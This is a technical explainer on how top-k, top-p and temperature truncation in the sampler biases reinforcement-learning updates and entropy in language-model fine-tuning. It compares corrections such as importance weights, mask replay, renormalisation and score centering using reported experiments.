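Without weights, entropy in the example is expected to fall by 0.0080 per unit of step size. Exact token-level weights reduce the fall to 0.0042, and the reply-level weight turns it into an increase of 0.0299.

### Importance weights in truncated training runs

Wang and colleagues measured how much of the drift remained in a 2-billion-parameter model, again using the entropy gap between their two ways of treating over-length replies. With exact token-level weights, 98% of the gap remained, in line with an average kept mass of 0.99. With the same ratios inside PPO's clipped objective, 103% remained. When the learner renormalised its probabilities over the kept set, the gap was −4% of its original size, about the same as with no truncation (−3%).

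A small simulated task in the same paper separates the effect of truncation from the effect of outdated sampler parameters. Without truncation, importance weights with clipping almost eliminated the effect of outdated replies. With truncation, the weights still corrected for age but did not correct the truncation error. A unit of average advantage changed entropy by −0.290, −0.301 and −0.246 when the replies were 2, 8 and 32 updates old, compared with −0.297 for fresh ones.

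Contributors to TRL, Hugging Face's training library, ran an independent test in pull request 7627 (2026), which adds renormalisation to one of the library's trainers. Wang and colleagues report the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 300 steps. With top-p 0.95 and top-k 512, entropy averaged 3.63 nats over the last 20 steps, equivalent to an even choice among about 38 tokens, although the run already used importance weights against the truncated distribution. Entropy was 0.69 nats with top-p set to 1, equivalent to an even choice between two tokens, and 0.54 nats with renormalisation.

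Each of these figures comes from a single run, so the difference between 0.69 and 0.54 may be due to chance. The jump to 3.63 is much larger, and it has the same cause and direction as the entropy explosions that Wang and colleagues produced with several seeds.

### Turning truncation off

The simplest fix is to sample from the full distribution. The support condition then holds, and the training program needs no extra data from the engine. Yang, Shi and colleagues turned off top-p for this reason when they trained a 30-billion-parameter model on outdated replies.

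The drawback is that, without the filters, the model again samples from the long tail of unlikely tokens. Some of these are reasonable choices, and sampling them is the only way to learn whether they help, but others can spoil the rest of the reply.

Rare tokens are also more exposed to numerical error. The engine and the training program compute slightly different logits from the same weights because they round and add numbers in different ways. *Taming the Tail* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that if no logit is off by more than ε, the log-probability of a token with probability p can be off by up to about 2ε(1 − p). With ε at 0.01, the limit is 0.0002 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.02 for a very rare one. A rare token is also more likely to be drawn when the engine's rounding has raised its probability, so these errors tend to have the same sign and add up over a long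 reply.

### Replaying the mask

Mask replay keeps truncation during sampling and restricts the learner to the same tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* calls this "Keep Sampling Mask" and uses it for top-p and top-k sampling. Wang and colleagues list Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 and Cognition's SWE-1.7 among the other systems that replay the mask.

The procedure has four steps:

1. At each position, the engine stores the kept set along with the token it drew.
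2. The training program computes the learner's logits for the full vocabulary and divides them by the sampling temperature.
3. It sets the logits of all tokens outside the stored set to minus infinity and applies the softmax to the rest.
4. It uses the resulting probabilities in both the numerator and the denominator of the PPO ratio, with the same stored set each time.

In the example, the learner's masked probability of "cold" is 0.25/0.90, or 0.278. The engine drew "cold" with the same probability, so the ratio starts at 1, as it should. Suppose an update then changes the full distribution to 0.48, 0.29, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.03. The kept mass is now 0.91, the masked probability of "cold" is 0.319 and the ratio is 1.15.

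The main drawback is storage. With top-k 20, storing 20 four-byte token IDs per position takes a manageable 2.7 gigabytes or so for a batch of 1,024 replies with 32,768 tokens each. Top-p alone has no fixed limit and can keep thousands of tokens where the probability distribution is flat. Storing one bit per position for each of the 152,000 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary avoids variable-length lists but takes about 640 gigabytes for the same batch.

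The engine must also expose the kept set, which FlashInfer's fast sampling routines do not do.

### Recomputing the kept set

A training program can avoid the storage by applying the engine's truncation rule to the learner's own logits and renormalising over the tokens that remain. Even when it applies the filters in the engine's order, rounding can produce a different set of tokens from the engine's.

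With top-p at 0.90, the filter stops after "wet" in exact arithmetic, because the probabilities of "fine", "cold" and "wet" add up to exactly 0.90. If rounding brings the total to 0.8999 in the engine and 0.9001 in the learner, the engine also keeps "odd" and the learner leaves it out. If the engine then draws "odd", the learner's probability for it would be zero and its log-probability minus infinity, which would break the update. Even if the engine draws "fine", its probability is 0.515 in the engine, which keeps four tokens, and 0.556 in the learner, which keeps three.

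Wang and colleagues used this method in their runs. About 0.06% of the sampled tokens, or about five in a reply of 8,192 tokens, fell outside the recomputed set, and they fixed this by adding each such token to the set. The figure does not count positions where the sets differed but both contained the sampled token. The remaining disagreement did little harm in these runs, since the measured drift fell to about the level of untruncated sampling.

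The method becomes less reliable once the learner's weights have changed. Suppose earlier updates on the same batch have raised the probability of "fine" to 0.62 and of "cold" to 0.24. With top-p 0.85, a newly recomputed set contains only those two words, but the batch still contains replies in which the engine drew "wet". The program can avoid this by recomputing the set once, before the first update, and keeping it fixed. If the engine sampled with weights older than the learner's at that point, the program can't recover the engine's set from the learner's logits and needs a stored mask.

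### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin approach the problem from the gradient. They subtract from every sampled score its expected value under the sampler:

centered score = ∇ log π(a) − Σ_v μ(v) ∇ log π(v)

The average over tokens drawn from μ is now zero by construction, and a constant advantage has no expected effect. Suppose the engine draws "cold" under top-p 0.85, with an advantage of 1:

| Token | Score | Expected score | Centered score |
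|---|---|---|---|
| fine | −0.500 | +0.056 | −0.556 |
| cold | +0.750 | +0.028 | +0.722 |
| wet | −0.150 | +0.017 | −0.167 |
| odd | −0.070 | −0.070 | 0 |
| green | −0.030 | −0.030 | 0 |

The centered score is zero for the logits of "odd" and "green". Its entry for "cold" is 1 minus that token's truncated probability, and its entries for "fine" and "wet" are the negatives of their truncated probabilities. This is the ordinary softmax score of a model whose vocabulary contains only these three tokens.

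The match is exact for every truncated sampler. Let π_S be the learner renormalised over the kept set, so that log π_S(a) = log π(a) − log π(S). With S held fixed, the gradient of the second term is

∇ log π(S) = Σ_{v in S} ∇π(v) / π(S) = Σ_{v in S} ( π(v) / π(S) ) · ∇ log π(v) = Σ_v μ(v) ∇ log π(v)

because μ(v) = π(v)/π(S) on the kept set and zero elsewhere. Therefore

∇ log π_S(a) = ∇ log π(a) − Σ_v μ(v) ∇ log π(v)

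and the right-hand side is the centered score. Renormalising the learner over the kept set and centering the score are the same update. Li and colleagues had derived this identity for min-p in 2025. Wang and colleagues checked it by implementing both methods on the same small model, where the gradients differed by about three parts in a million, the level of rounding error.

Renormalisation and score centering give different results when the sampler differs from the learner in other ways in addition to truncation, such as running at lower precision or on older weights. Renormalisation then removes only the drift due to truncation, while score centering removes all the drift because it averages over the probabilities that the sampler used.

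### Storing only part of the distribution

Score centering needs the sampler's probability for every token that could have come up, not just for the one that did. Storing all 152,000 log-probabilities takes about 608 kilobytes per token, or 20 terabytes for the batch described above. Marek and Ryabinin therefore store only the 128 most probable tokens. For all others they use the learner's probabilities, multiplied by a factor ρ so that the total is one. Because the learner's own expected score is zero, the sum over the rest of the vocabulary drops out and the loss for one token becomes

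−A · ( log π(a) − Σ_{v in top 128} ( μ(v) − ρ · π(v) ) · log π(v) )

The program treats the factor μ(v) − ρ · π(v) as a constant when it takes the gradient. In all their settings, storing 128 or 32 tokens gave results about as good as storing the full distribution, and training with 128 took at most 1% longer than the baseline methods. These times come from their own sampler, which computes the probabilities as it generates. They did not measure the overhead in vLLM or SGLang.

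For a truncated sampler, the shortcut can be exact. With top-k 20, the stored tokens include every kept token, so ρ is zero. With top-p alone, a position with a flat distribution may keep more than 128 tokens, and the formula then assigns some probability to tokens the engine excluded.

The stored values must be processed log-probabilities. If the engine returns raw ones, μ(v) equals π(v) apart from rounding, so ρ is 1 and the correction is zero. Score centering then fails silently, as importance weighting does, and for the same reason.

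### Score centering compared with importance weights

Marek and Ryabinin tested the method against eight corrections based on importance weights. None of the experiments truncated the sampler. The mismatch came from noise in the sampler's weights, quantisation (storing numbers with fewer bits) or outdated weights. Marek and Ryabinin made all three severe so that differences would show within a few hundred steps. Every method used group-centered rewards and took one plain gradient step per batch.

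The smaller experiments trained Qwen3-0.6B on the Countdown puzzle, with three seeds for each method. Under the mildest noise, capping the weights at 2 kept training stable. At the two higher noise levels, the capped runs collapsed at about step 180 and step 40. Only score centering, alone or combined with importance weights, avoided collapse under the strongest noise. Score centering was also among the best methods when the sampler used 8-bit integers.

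The ranking changed when the engine received new model weights only every 64 steps. Score centering then worked best in combination with importance weights and less well alone. Marek and Ryabinin's explanation is that centering removes the drift but still measures the relation between tokens and rewards under the sampler's distribution. Importance weights shift that measurement toward the learner's distribution, which matters more when the two distributions have moved far apart.

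The larger experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics problems, with replies of up to 1,024 tokens. The accuracies below are for replies sampled during training. The cache in the table holds the engine's intermediate results for earlier tokens.

| Sampler precision | No correction | Weights capped at 2 | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | 58% | similar | similar |
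| Same, with a 4-bit cache | collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers, 4-bit cache | below 5% | 12% | 30% |

Each method had one run in the first row. In the last two rows, score centering had five and four runs, and capped weights had four and three. Score centering therefore has a clear advantage only under the most extreme quantisation, and a team with a mild mismatch would have seen little difference over 800 steps. Marek and Ryabinin argue that drift accumulates, so a mild mismatch might cause the same damage in a longer run, but they did not test this.

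These comparisons give little indication of how large the benefit is for top-k and top-p. With an untruncated sampler, drift returns only because the weights are capped. Under truncation alone, the weight never exceeds 1, so a cap of 2 has no effect and the drift remains even with exact weights. The evidence that centering works under truncation comes from the identity with renormalisation and from runs by Wang and colleagues and the TRL contributors, who renormalised.

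### What the repaired learner optimises

Every fix that keeps truncation makes training on-policy for the truncated policy. Training then improves the reward the model earns with the filters on, just as training with a matched temperature improves the reward at that temperature. This is the right objective if the finished model will run with the same filters. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, renormalisation brought accuracy to about the level of untruncated sampling.

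The repaired learner receives no update at many positions. When a single token's probability exceeds the top-p threshold, its renormalised probability is 1 and its log-probability is 0, so the gradient vanishes. The engine could sample only that token, so the reward carries no information about the position. An uncorrected learner still makes the token more or less likely, depending on the advantage. In the replies of the 9-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained, these positions make up 60% of the total but account for only 12% of the effect of a constant advantage on entropy, because the excluded probability is small.

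The truncated policy depends only on the relative odds of the kept tokens. Suppose a system samples with top-k 3, and training halves the full probabilities of "fine", "cold" and "wet" and spreads the lost probability over thousands of rare tokens. The masked probabilities of the three words would still be 0.556, 0.278 and 0.167. The reward would not change, the PPO ratio would stay at 1 and clipping would have no effect. Top-p limits this shift because the filter admits more tokens when the kept ones no longer add up to p.

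The difference appears when someone runs the model without the filters. Li and colleagues prove that the expected rewards of the full and truncated policies differ by at most

R_max · T · ( 1 − Z_min )

where R_max is the largest reward, T the number of tokens in the reply and Z_min the smallest kept mass at any prefix. With top-p 0.95, a reply of 1,000 tokens and a maximum reward of 1, the limit could be as high as 50, which guarantees nothing because the rewards can differ by at most 1. Anyone who trains with top-k or top-p and plans to deploy without them has to measure the full policy directly.

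### Tokens that the engine never draws

The repair stops the update from directly changing the logits of excluded tokens, which otherwise rise and fall with the average advantage. Their probabilities can still change, because all probabilities must add up to one. If only "cold" earns a reward, the repaired update at a step size of 0.1 makes "odd" and "green" about 0.3% more likely, because "fine" loses more probability than "cold" gains. If only "fine" earns a reward, they become about 0.7% less likely. A real network also shares its weights across prefixes, so updates on other prefixes can change these logits too.

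None of these changes depends on whether the excluded tokens are good. Suppose "green" were the only token that led to a correct answer. A sampler without truncation would draw it 3% of the time, so a group of 64 replies to the same prompt would have an 86% chance of containing it at least once. Under top-p 0.85, the probability is zero in every batch until some other change lifts "green" into the kept set. The gradient doesn't account for this possibility, because it is computed with the kept set held fixed.

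The harm from excluding tokens depends on the filter. A token outside top-k 20 or top-p 0.95 is usually a poor choice, and leaving it out avoids many bad replies. But the filters rank tokens by the model's current probabilities, and reinforcement learning is most useful where those probabilities are wrong. Keeping the excluded probability under control also requires a term that covers the full vocabulary, such as a KL penalty computed directly from the probabilities of the learner and the reference model.

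### Restricting the vocabulary on purpose

Limiting a policy's choices predates RLHF. Many game-playing programs mask out moves that are illegal in the current position. Huang and Ontañón (2020) compared agents that applied the mask only when choosing a move with agents that also applied it when computing the gradient. These correspond to an uncorrected learner and mask replay, respectively.

NLPO, introduced in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), was an early version of this approach for language models. It keeps a second copy of the policy, called the masking policy, and updates it only at fixed intervals. The masking policy's top-p tokens form the allowed vocabulary. NLPO sets the learner's probabilities for all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. This restriction was designed into the method to spare the learner irrelevant words,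 rather than carried over from the generation settings.

Li and colleagues restrict the vocabulary for numerical reasons. They remove only tokens whose probability is less than e⁻¹³ (about 2.3 in a million) times that of the most probable token. In the five-token example, the threshold would be roughly one in a million, and all five tokens would stay. The engine and the training program each apply the rule to their own logits and renormalise, and the ratio of the two resulting probabilities is the importance weight. If the engine draws a token that the training program has removed, the weight is zero and the sample is lost. If the engine removes a token that the training program keeps, the support condition is violated. Li and colleagues expect this to be rare for any token that matters, since the two programs' probabilities differ least for probable tokens.

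The code sets the removed logits to −50 instead of minus infinity, which avoids invalid gradients in 16-bit arithmetic. It also excludes the choice of which tokens to keep from the gradient.

They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems with replies of up to 16,384 tokens and tested it on the 2025 AIME, averaging over 16 attempts per problem. Training without correction collapsed early. Capped importance weights alone left a large gap between the engine's and the learner's probabilities. Restricting the vocabulary kept the gap stable and, combined with a rule that drops tokens with extreme ratios, raised the score 26.55% above the best that uncorrected training reached. The paper reports results for only one threshold, so it does not show how much more of the tail a system could remove before the loss of token choices outweighed the gain in stability.

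Li and colleagues call the resulting bias negligible because the kept mass is close to 1 at nearly every prefix, but their bound is too loose to prove this. For a reply of 16,384 tokens, a single prefix with an excluded mass of 0.0001 raises the bound to 1.6, more than the largest possible difference between a correct and an incorrect answer. The argument for a small bias depends on how little probability the threshold removes in practice, which a training program can measure at every position from the learner's logits.

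## How truncated sampling changes entropy and accuracy during training

Without a correction, a filter such as top-p pulls the learner toward the sampler after promising partial replies and pushes it away after poor ones. This drift shows up in the learner's entropy, which many teams monitor during training. When entropy falls close to zero, the replies to a prompt become nearly identical and provide little to learn from, and when it climbs to several nats, they become incoherent. In a preprint dated 30 October 2026, Wang and colleagues work out whether an adjusted sampler raises or lowers entropy and test the result on models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

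### What one sampled token does to entropy

Suppose the engine draws token a with advantage A, and the training program takes a gradient step of size η on the logits. To first order, the entropy at that prefix changes by

ΔH = −η · A · Φ(a)

Φ(a) = u(a) − Σ_v π(v) · u(v), where u(v) = π(v) · ( log π(v) + H )

Here u(v) is the rate at which entropy falls as the logit of v rises. It is positive only for tokens with a probability above e^(−H). In the five-token example that threshold is 0.28, and only "fine" exceeds it.

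| Token | π | u | Φ | Entropy change at step size 0.1, advantage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.50 | +0.288 | +0.174 | −0.017 |
| cold | 0.25 | −0.029 | −0.143 | +0.014 |
| wet | 0.15 | −0.094 | −0.208 | +0.021 |
| odd | 0.07 | −0.097 | −0.211 | +0.021 |
| green | 0.03 | −0.067 | −0.181 | +0.018 |

Reinforcing "fine" concentrates the distribution, while reinforcing any other token spreads it out. A negative advantage reverses both effects. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise derives the direction of the entropy change from whether the update rewards or penalises the token and from a score that depends on the token's probability.

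Under exact sampling, "fine" contributes 0.50 × 0.174 = 0.087 to the average of Φ, and the other four tokens together contribute −0.087. A constant advantage therefore leaves entropy unchanged on average, and only the relation between advantage and probability matters. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use that relation to explain why entropy falls. Tokens that the model already prefers tend to have higher advantages, so the covariance between probability and advantage is mostly positive and entropy keeps dropping. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters for 2,400 gradient steps. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps.

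### The sign theorem

If the engine draws tokens from μ instead of π, the average of Φ is no longer zero. Wang and colleagues call this average the sharpness gap of the sampler:

δ(μ) = Σ_a μ(a) · Φ(a)

A constant advantage c then changes entropy, on average and to first order, by −η · c · δ(μ). They prove that δ(μ) is positive for any sampler sharper than the learner and negative for any flatter sampler, provided that the learner's distribution is not uniform. A positive c therefore lowers entropy and a negative c raises it under top-k, top-p, min-p or a temperature below 1. A temperature above 1 reverses both effects.

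| Sampler | Sharpness gap δ | Effect of a positive constant |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | none |
| Min-p 0.1 | +0.006 | entropy falls |
| Top-p 0.85 | +0.022 | entropy falls |
| Top-k 2 | +0.069 | entropy falls |
| T = 0.5 | +0.084 | entropy falls |
| T = 2 | −0.057 | entropy rises |
| T = 2, then top-k 3 | −0.018 | entropy rises |
| T = 2, then top-k 2 | +0.043 | entropy falls |

For the top-p row, the formula predicts that entropy falls by 0.0022 nats at a step size of 0.1 and c = 1. The expected update changes the five logits by +0.0056, +0.0028, +0.0017, −0.0070 and −0.0030, and recomputing the softmax gives the same fall of 0.0022, from 1.2691 to 1.2668.

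The last two rows combine a high temperature with truncation, which the theorem does not cover. In these cases, whether the learner's entropy rises or falls depends on where the distribution is truncated. The top-k 3 sampler has lower entropy than the learner (1.07 against 1.27 nats), yet a small step toward it raises the learner's entropy. Comparing the two entropies therefore does not reliably predict the direction of the change.

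The proof begins with truncation. For a kept set S, the gap equals the discarded probability times the average u of the kept tokens minus that of the discarded ones. With top-p 0.85, this is 0.10 × (0.136 + 0.088) = 0.022. The difference in averages is always positive. If S contains only tokens above the threshold e^(−H), every kept token has a u at least as high as any discarded token's, because u grows with probability in that range. Otherwise, S contains all the tokens above the threshold, so every discarded token has a negative u and the kept tokens have a positive average.

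The same result holds for the other sharper samplers because each is a mixture of truncations. For example, sampling at T = 0.5 gives the same distribution as choosing a rule at random before each draw: top-k 1 with probability 0.37, top-k 2 with 0.22, top-k 3 with 0.21, top-k 4 with 0.11 and no truncation with 0.09. The gap of a mixture is the weighted average of the gaps of its parts, so it can't be negative if none of theirs is. A flatter sampler is a mixture of rules that keep only the least probable tokens, so its gap has the opposite sign.

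### Net advantage: the constant that group centering leaves behind

Group centering leaves a constant behind because long replies carry more weight in the loss, and they also fail more often. That constant is the average advantage per token, which Wang and colleagues call the net advantage:

N = Σ_i L_i · A_i / Σ_i L_i

where L_i is the number of tokens that reply i contributes to the loss.

Its sign can depend on how the system treats replies that reach the length limit before giving an answer. For example, with a limit of 2,000 tokens, a group of four might contain two correct replies of 600 tokens each, a wrong one of 800, and one that was cut off at the limit. Correct replies receive a reward of 1 and all others receive 0.

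| Treatment of the over-length reply | Advantage of correct replies | Advantage of the others | Net advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| Exclude it from the loss, but not from the mean | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.10 |
| Remove it before computing the mean | +0.33 | −0.67 | −0.07 |
| Count it as a failure, with a length-weighted mean | +0.70 | −0.30 | 0 |

Counting the reply as a failure adds 2,000 tokens with a negative advantage to the loss. Excluding it from the loss removes those tokens, but its reward of zero still lowers the mean, which raises the advantage of the other three replies. With a sharper sampler, the sign theorem predicts that entropy will rise if the reply is counted as a failure and fall if it is excluded. In the last row, the baseline weights each reward by the length of its reply, which makes the net advantage exactly zero.

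### Entropy in the 2-billion-parameter runs

Wang and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen3.5-2B with competition-style mathematics problems. Each step used 16 prompts, one optimizer update and no entropy bonus. Replies were limited to 2,048 tokens, and about 30% reached that limit. At the start, they generated one reply to each of 64 held-out problems, then measured the learner's full entropy along those same replies before every update. They fitted a line to the measurements from the first 15 steps.

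The slopes below are in thousandths of a nat per step. The learner always ran at temperature 1.

| Sampler | Over-length replies excluded | Counted as failures | Counted as failures, net advantage zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | −9.4 | +11.9 | +2.4 |
| Same, renormalised learner | +0.1 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Exact | −0.4 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| T = 0.7, no truncation | −13.5 | +20.3 | +4.3 |
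| T = 1.2, no truncation | +21.5 | −11.6 | −6.6 |

Under truncation, the average net advantage was +0.30 when over-length replies were excluded and −0.08 when they counted as failures. Entropy started at 0.30 nats and, in 15 steps, fell by about 0.14 under the first rule and rose by about 0.18 under the second. The signs reversed in all three seeds at T = 1.2, the only flatter sampler in the study. The T = 0.7 row is based on two seeds.

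The renormalised runs show that the filters alone do not cause the effect, because the engine truncated in those runs too. Excluding replies also has consequences unrelated to the sampler. *EasyPPO* (2026) notes that leaving out cut-off replies biases the policy update, and Wang and colleagues find that it shifts training toward replies that finish. In the exact-sampling runs, however, the two rules differed by only 0.7 thousandths of a nat per step, compared with 21.3 thousandths under truncation.

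Changing the rule for over-length replies also changes which replies enter the loss, so Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test that kept the rule fixed. They counted over-length replies as failures and added different constants to each group's advantages, which moved the net advantage from −0.157 to +0.066. Under truncation, the entropy slope fell linearly from +18.8 to −4.1 thousandths of a nat per step. Each unit increase in net advantage changed the slope by −106.8 thousandths under truncation and by +1.1, with a standard error of 2.7, under exact sampling. They also removed the rewards and trained for five steps with every advantage set to +1 or to −1. Half the difference between the two final entropies was −0.079 nats with truncation and −0.001 without.

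The line predicts a slope of about −29 for the exclusion rule, but the measured slope was −9.4. Exclusion removes the over-length replies, whose sharpness gaps are 1.5 times as large as those of completed replies, so each unit of net advantage changes entropy less. The Adam optimizer also dampens the effect of large gradients. The drift computed from the gap at every sampled position predicts the entropy slope better, with a correlation of 0.97 across 35 runs with 13 different rules. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between measured entropy changes and the on-policy covariance. It suggests that the theory may fail because it assumes plain gradient steps rather than Adam. The theory of sampler mismatch makes the same assumption and also assumes that each prefix has its own logits, so it does not guarantee the close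 fit found in these experiments.

A prediction made before the runs gives further support. If the loss gives every reply the same total weight regardless of length, the net advantage becomes zero when over-length replies count as failures but stays positive when they are excluded. The slope should therefore shrink only when they count as failures. It fell to about +2.0 in that case and stayed at about −9.4 with exclusion.

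### Mild filters, importance weights and repeated updates

Milder filters reduced the problem less than one might expect. The difference between the two rules was 0.0365 nats per step with top-p 0.8, 0.0213 with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95, and still 0.0059 with top-p 0.99, which discards at most 1% of the probability at any position.

Token-level importance weights barely reduce this difference, but dividing the learner's logits by the sampling temperature cut it to 2% of its original size at T = 0.7.

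Nearly all of the sevenfold increase under four clipped updates per batch came from rising entropy. When over-length replies counted as failures, the entropy slope grew from about 12 to between 124 and 140 thousandths of a nat per step, a rise of roughly 2 nats over 15 steps. When they were excluded, the slope went only from −9.4 to about −15. Clipping can shift entropy by itself. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy* (2025) shows that the lower limit raises entropy, the upper limit lowers it, and the usual settings reduce it overall, even when rewards are random. That effect is too small to explain the rise here, since the slopes with four updates under exact sampling were all between −1 and −5.

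### Accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter model

To measure the effect on accuracy, Wang and colleagues trained MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, a reasoning model, for ten steps with four seeds per arm. Replies could be up to 8,192 tokens long. Over-length replies counted as failures, and long completed replies lost part of their reward. The table gives percent accuracy on 300 held-out problems and two public test sets.

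| Arm | Held-out | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Change in entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 78.7 | – | – | – |
| Truncated, uncorrected | 75.3 | 85.0 | 36.9 | +0.215 |
| Truncated, net advantage zero | 83.5 | 92.4 | 48.8 | +0.016 |
| Truncated, renormalised learner | 84.2 | 91.5 | 50.0 | +0.035 |
| Exact sampling | 84.0 | 92.2 | 49.6 | +0.007 |
| Exact sampling, net advantage zero | 84.2 | 91.8 | 50.6 | +0.009 |

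Renormalising the learner's probabilities added 8.8 points over the uncorrected runs (95% interval 2.6 to 15.1), with a gain in every seed. Setting the net advantage to zero added 8.2 points under truncation but 0.2 under exact sampling, so the baseline mattered only when the sampler and the learner differed.

All arms continued from step 20 of an earlier run that had trained with the uncorrected filters. Some of the gain in the corrected arms may therefore be recovery from earlier damage, so the 8.8 points do not measure the benefit for a fresh model. The arms also inherited the optimizer state from that run, but resetting it in two seeds left the zero-net-advantage rule with a similar lead, 83.5% against 76.0%.

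The starting figure of 78.7% comes from a single evaluation with a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the decline to 75.3% is less certain than the difference between the arms. The results also do not show how any arm performs without filters, because the truncated sampler produced all the test replies, including those of the models trained with exact sampling.

### Why a net advantage of zero only delays the rise

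The length-weighted baseline looked as good as a renormalised learner after ten steps, but it failed over 100 steps on the 2B model. When the only change was to count over-length replies as failures, entropy passed 0.5 nats at step 17 and held-out accuracy fell from 45.8% to zero by step 50. When the net advantage was zero, entropy passed 0.5 nats at step 34 or 35 and later peaked between 4.5 and 7.3 nats. A uniform distribution over the 20 tokens the engine could sample has an entropy of only 3.0 nats, so the learner had moved a substantial part of its probability onto tokens that could never appear in the batch.

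The rest of the effect on entropy comes from a covariance between advantages and sharpness gaps. Wrong replies tend to include positions where the model is less confident, and the filters discard more there. In the 9B model, the average gap was 0.0055 on wrong replies and 0.0040 on correct ones. Suppose that half the tokens have an advantage of −0.5 and the larger gap, and the other half have +0.5 and the smaller one. The net advantage is zero, but the average of advantage times gap is (−0.5 × 0.0055 + 0.5 × 0.0040) / 2, or about −0.0004, so entropy rises.

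This push strengthens as it proceeds. Wang and colleagues show why in a simplified model with k equally likely tokens inside the kept set and a long tail of equally unlikely ones outside it. If x is the discarded probability, a constant advantage c changes it at the rate

dx/dt = −η · c · κ · x² · (1 − x), with κ = 1/k + 1/(V − k)

where V is the size of the vocabulary. When c is negative, x grows, and the x² term makes it grow faster and faster. At x = 0.06 it moves about four times as fast as at 0.03. Going from 3% to 6% takes as long as going from 6% all the way to 50%. When c is positive, x shrinks and the same term slows the change, so x approaches zero only in proportion to 1/t.

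When training pushes probability toward the discarded tokens after failed prefixes and pulls it back after successful ones, the push eventually dominates, even if the two cancel at the start. Ordinary learning counteracts the push by making the language model more confident. In the simplified model, learning reverses the push if the discarded probability starts below a certain threshold, but above that threshold the discarded probability keeps growing.

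Two experiments test the feedback. In the first, dividing the starting model's logits by 1.2 raised its entropy from 0.30 to 0.40 nats. With truncation and a net advantage of zero, entropy then passed 1.0 nats at steps 25 and 28, compared with steps 43 to 46 when training started from the unmodified model. With exact sampling, it returned to about 0.30. In the second, Wang and colleagues kept the net advantage at +0.05 to counter the upward pressure on entropy. Entropy fell to about 0.20 nats by steps 40 to 45, then rose as the covariance term became larger than the fixed compensation.

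By contrast, Marek and Ryabinin found that training with a refreshed sampler was least stable when all rewards were positive. Their sampler used slightly perturbed weights, which do not necessarily favour the more probable tokens. The sign theorem therefore does not apply to it, and a positive constant that is relatively safe under top-k may not be safe under other kinds of mismatch.

### Corrections over 100 steps

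| Run (truncated unless noted) | Seeds | Final entropy (nats) | Final held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net advantage zero | 3 | 4.5 to 6.5 | 22% |
| Net advantage +0.05 | 2 | 0.40 and 0.87 | 64% and 33% |
| Net advantage zero, top-p 0.95 without top-k | 2 | 0.72 and 1.08 | 61% |
| Over-length replies excluded | 3 | 0.07 | 65% |
| Renormalised learner | 2 | 0.21 and 0.26 | 69% |
| Gap-weighted baseline | 3 | 0.20 to 0.29 | 69% |
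| Shift recomputed for every batch | 3 | 0.14 to 0.20 | 70% |
| Fixed shift of +0.13 | 2 | 0.15 and 0.27 | 69% |
| Exact sampling, net advantage zero | 2 | 0.22 and 0.26 | 70% |

The gap-weighted baseline weights each reward by the reply's length and average sharpness gap. In the group of four above, if the over-length reply has a gap 1.5 times that of the others, this baseline is 1,200 / 5,000, or 0.24, instead of the length-weighted 0.30. The net advantage becomes +0.06, just enough to offset the covariance. Adding one constant, recomputed at every step, to all advantages in the batch offsets the covariance for the batch as a whole.

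Both methods do not change the learner's probabilities, but computing the gaps requires the learner's full logits at every position. Renormalisation uses the same logits and removes the drift at each prefix. A baseline only makes the effects on total entropy cancel and can still move individual tokens in the wrong direction, so a team that can renormalise has little reason to choose a baseline. The fixed shift of +0.13 requires no gaps at run time, but its size came from the average of the recomputed shifts, and +0.05 was too small.

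Using top-p without top-k limited the damage, and entropy peaked at 1.4 to 1.7 nats before falling. Top-p discards at most 5% of the probability, which bounds the drift at each step, but Wang and colleagues point out that this bound does not by itself explain why entropy fell.

Excluding over-length replies lowered entropy to 0.07 nats, but accuracy at step 100 was only a few points below that of the corrected runs, with three seeds between 61% and 69%. Low entropy therefore harmed accuracy much less than high entropy did here, at least when accuracy was measured with one reply per problem. Entropy does not track accuracy reliably in other work either. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a method called GTPO brought entropy close to zero early in training and still reached 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH-500 with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The same study found that no ranking of methods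 held across model sizes and measures of accuracy.

### A second model family and independent evidence

On OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, entropy again diverged between the two treatments of over-length replies in the predicted direction, by 0.0027 and 0.0029 nats per step in two seeds. Under exact sampling, the difference was at most 0.0001 nats per step. The effect was about an eighth as large as on Qwen3.5-2B, although the sharpness gap and the computed drift were similar. The theory predicts the direction but not how strongly a given network responds, and Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. A team therefore cannot use the 9B model's accuracy loss to estimate the loss for its own model.

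No independent group appears to have replicated these experiments yet. They all use mathematics problems, most conditions were run with two or three seeds, and the long runs use one small model. The single-run comparison by TRL's contributors shows an effect in the same direction but does not test the sign theorem.

Experiments with temperature independently support the signs of these effects. In *SCOPE-RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on batches of 512 prompts with eight replies each, and mixed in 64 extra replies sampled at another temperature. They computed the probabilities of these extra replies using the learner at temperature 1. Successful replies sampled at a high temperature raised entropy, while failed ones lowered it faster than ordinary GRPO did. At a low temperature, both effects reversed. Changing the temperature of the whole batch, without separating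 successes from failures, did not stop entropy from falling.

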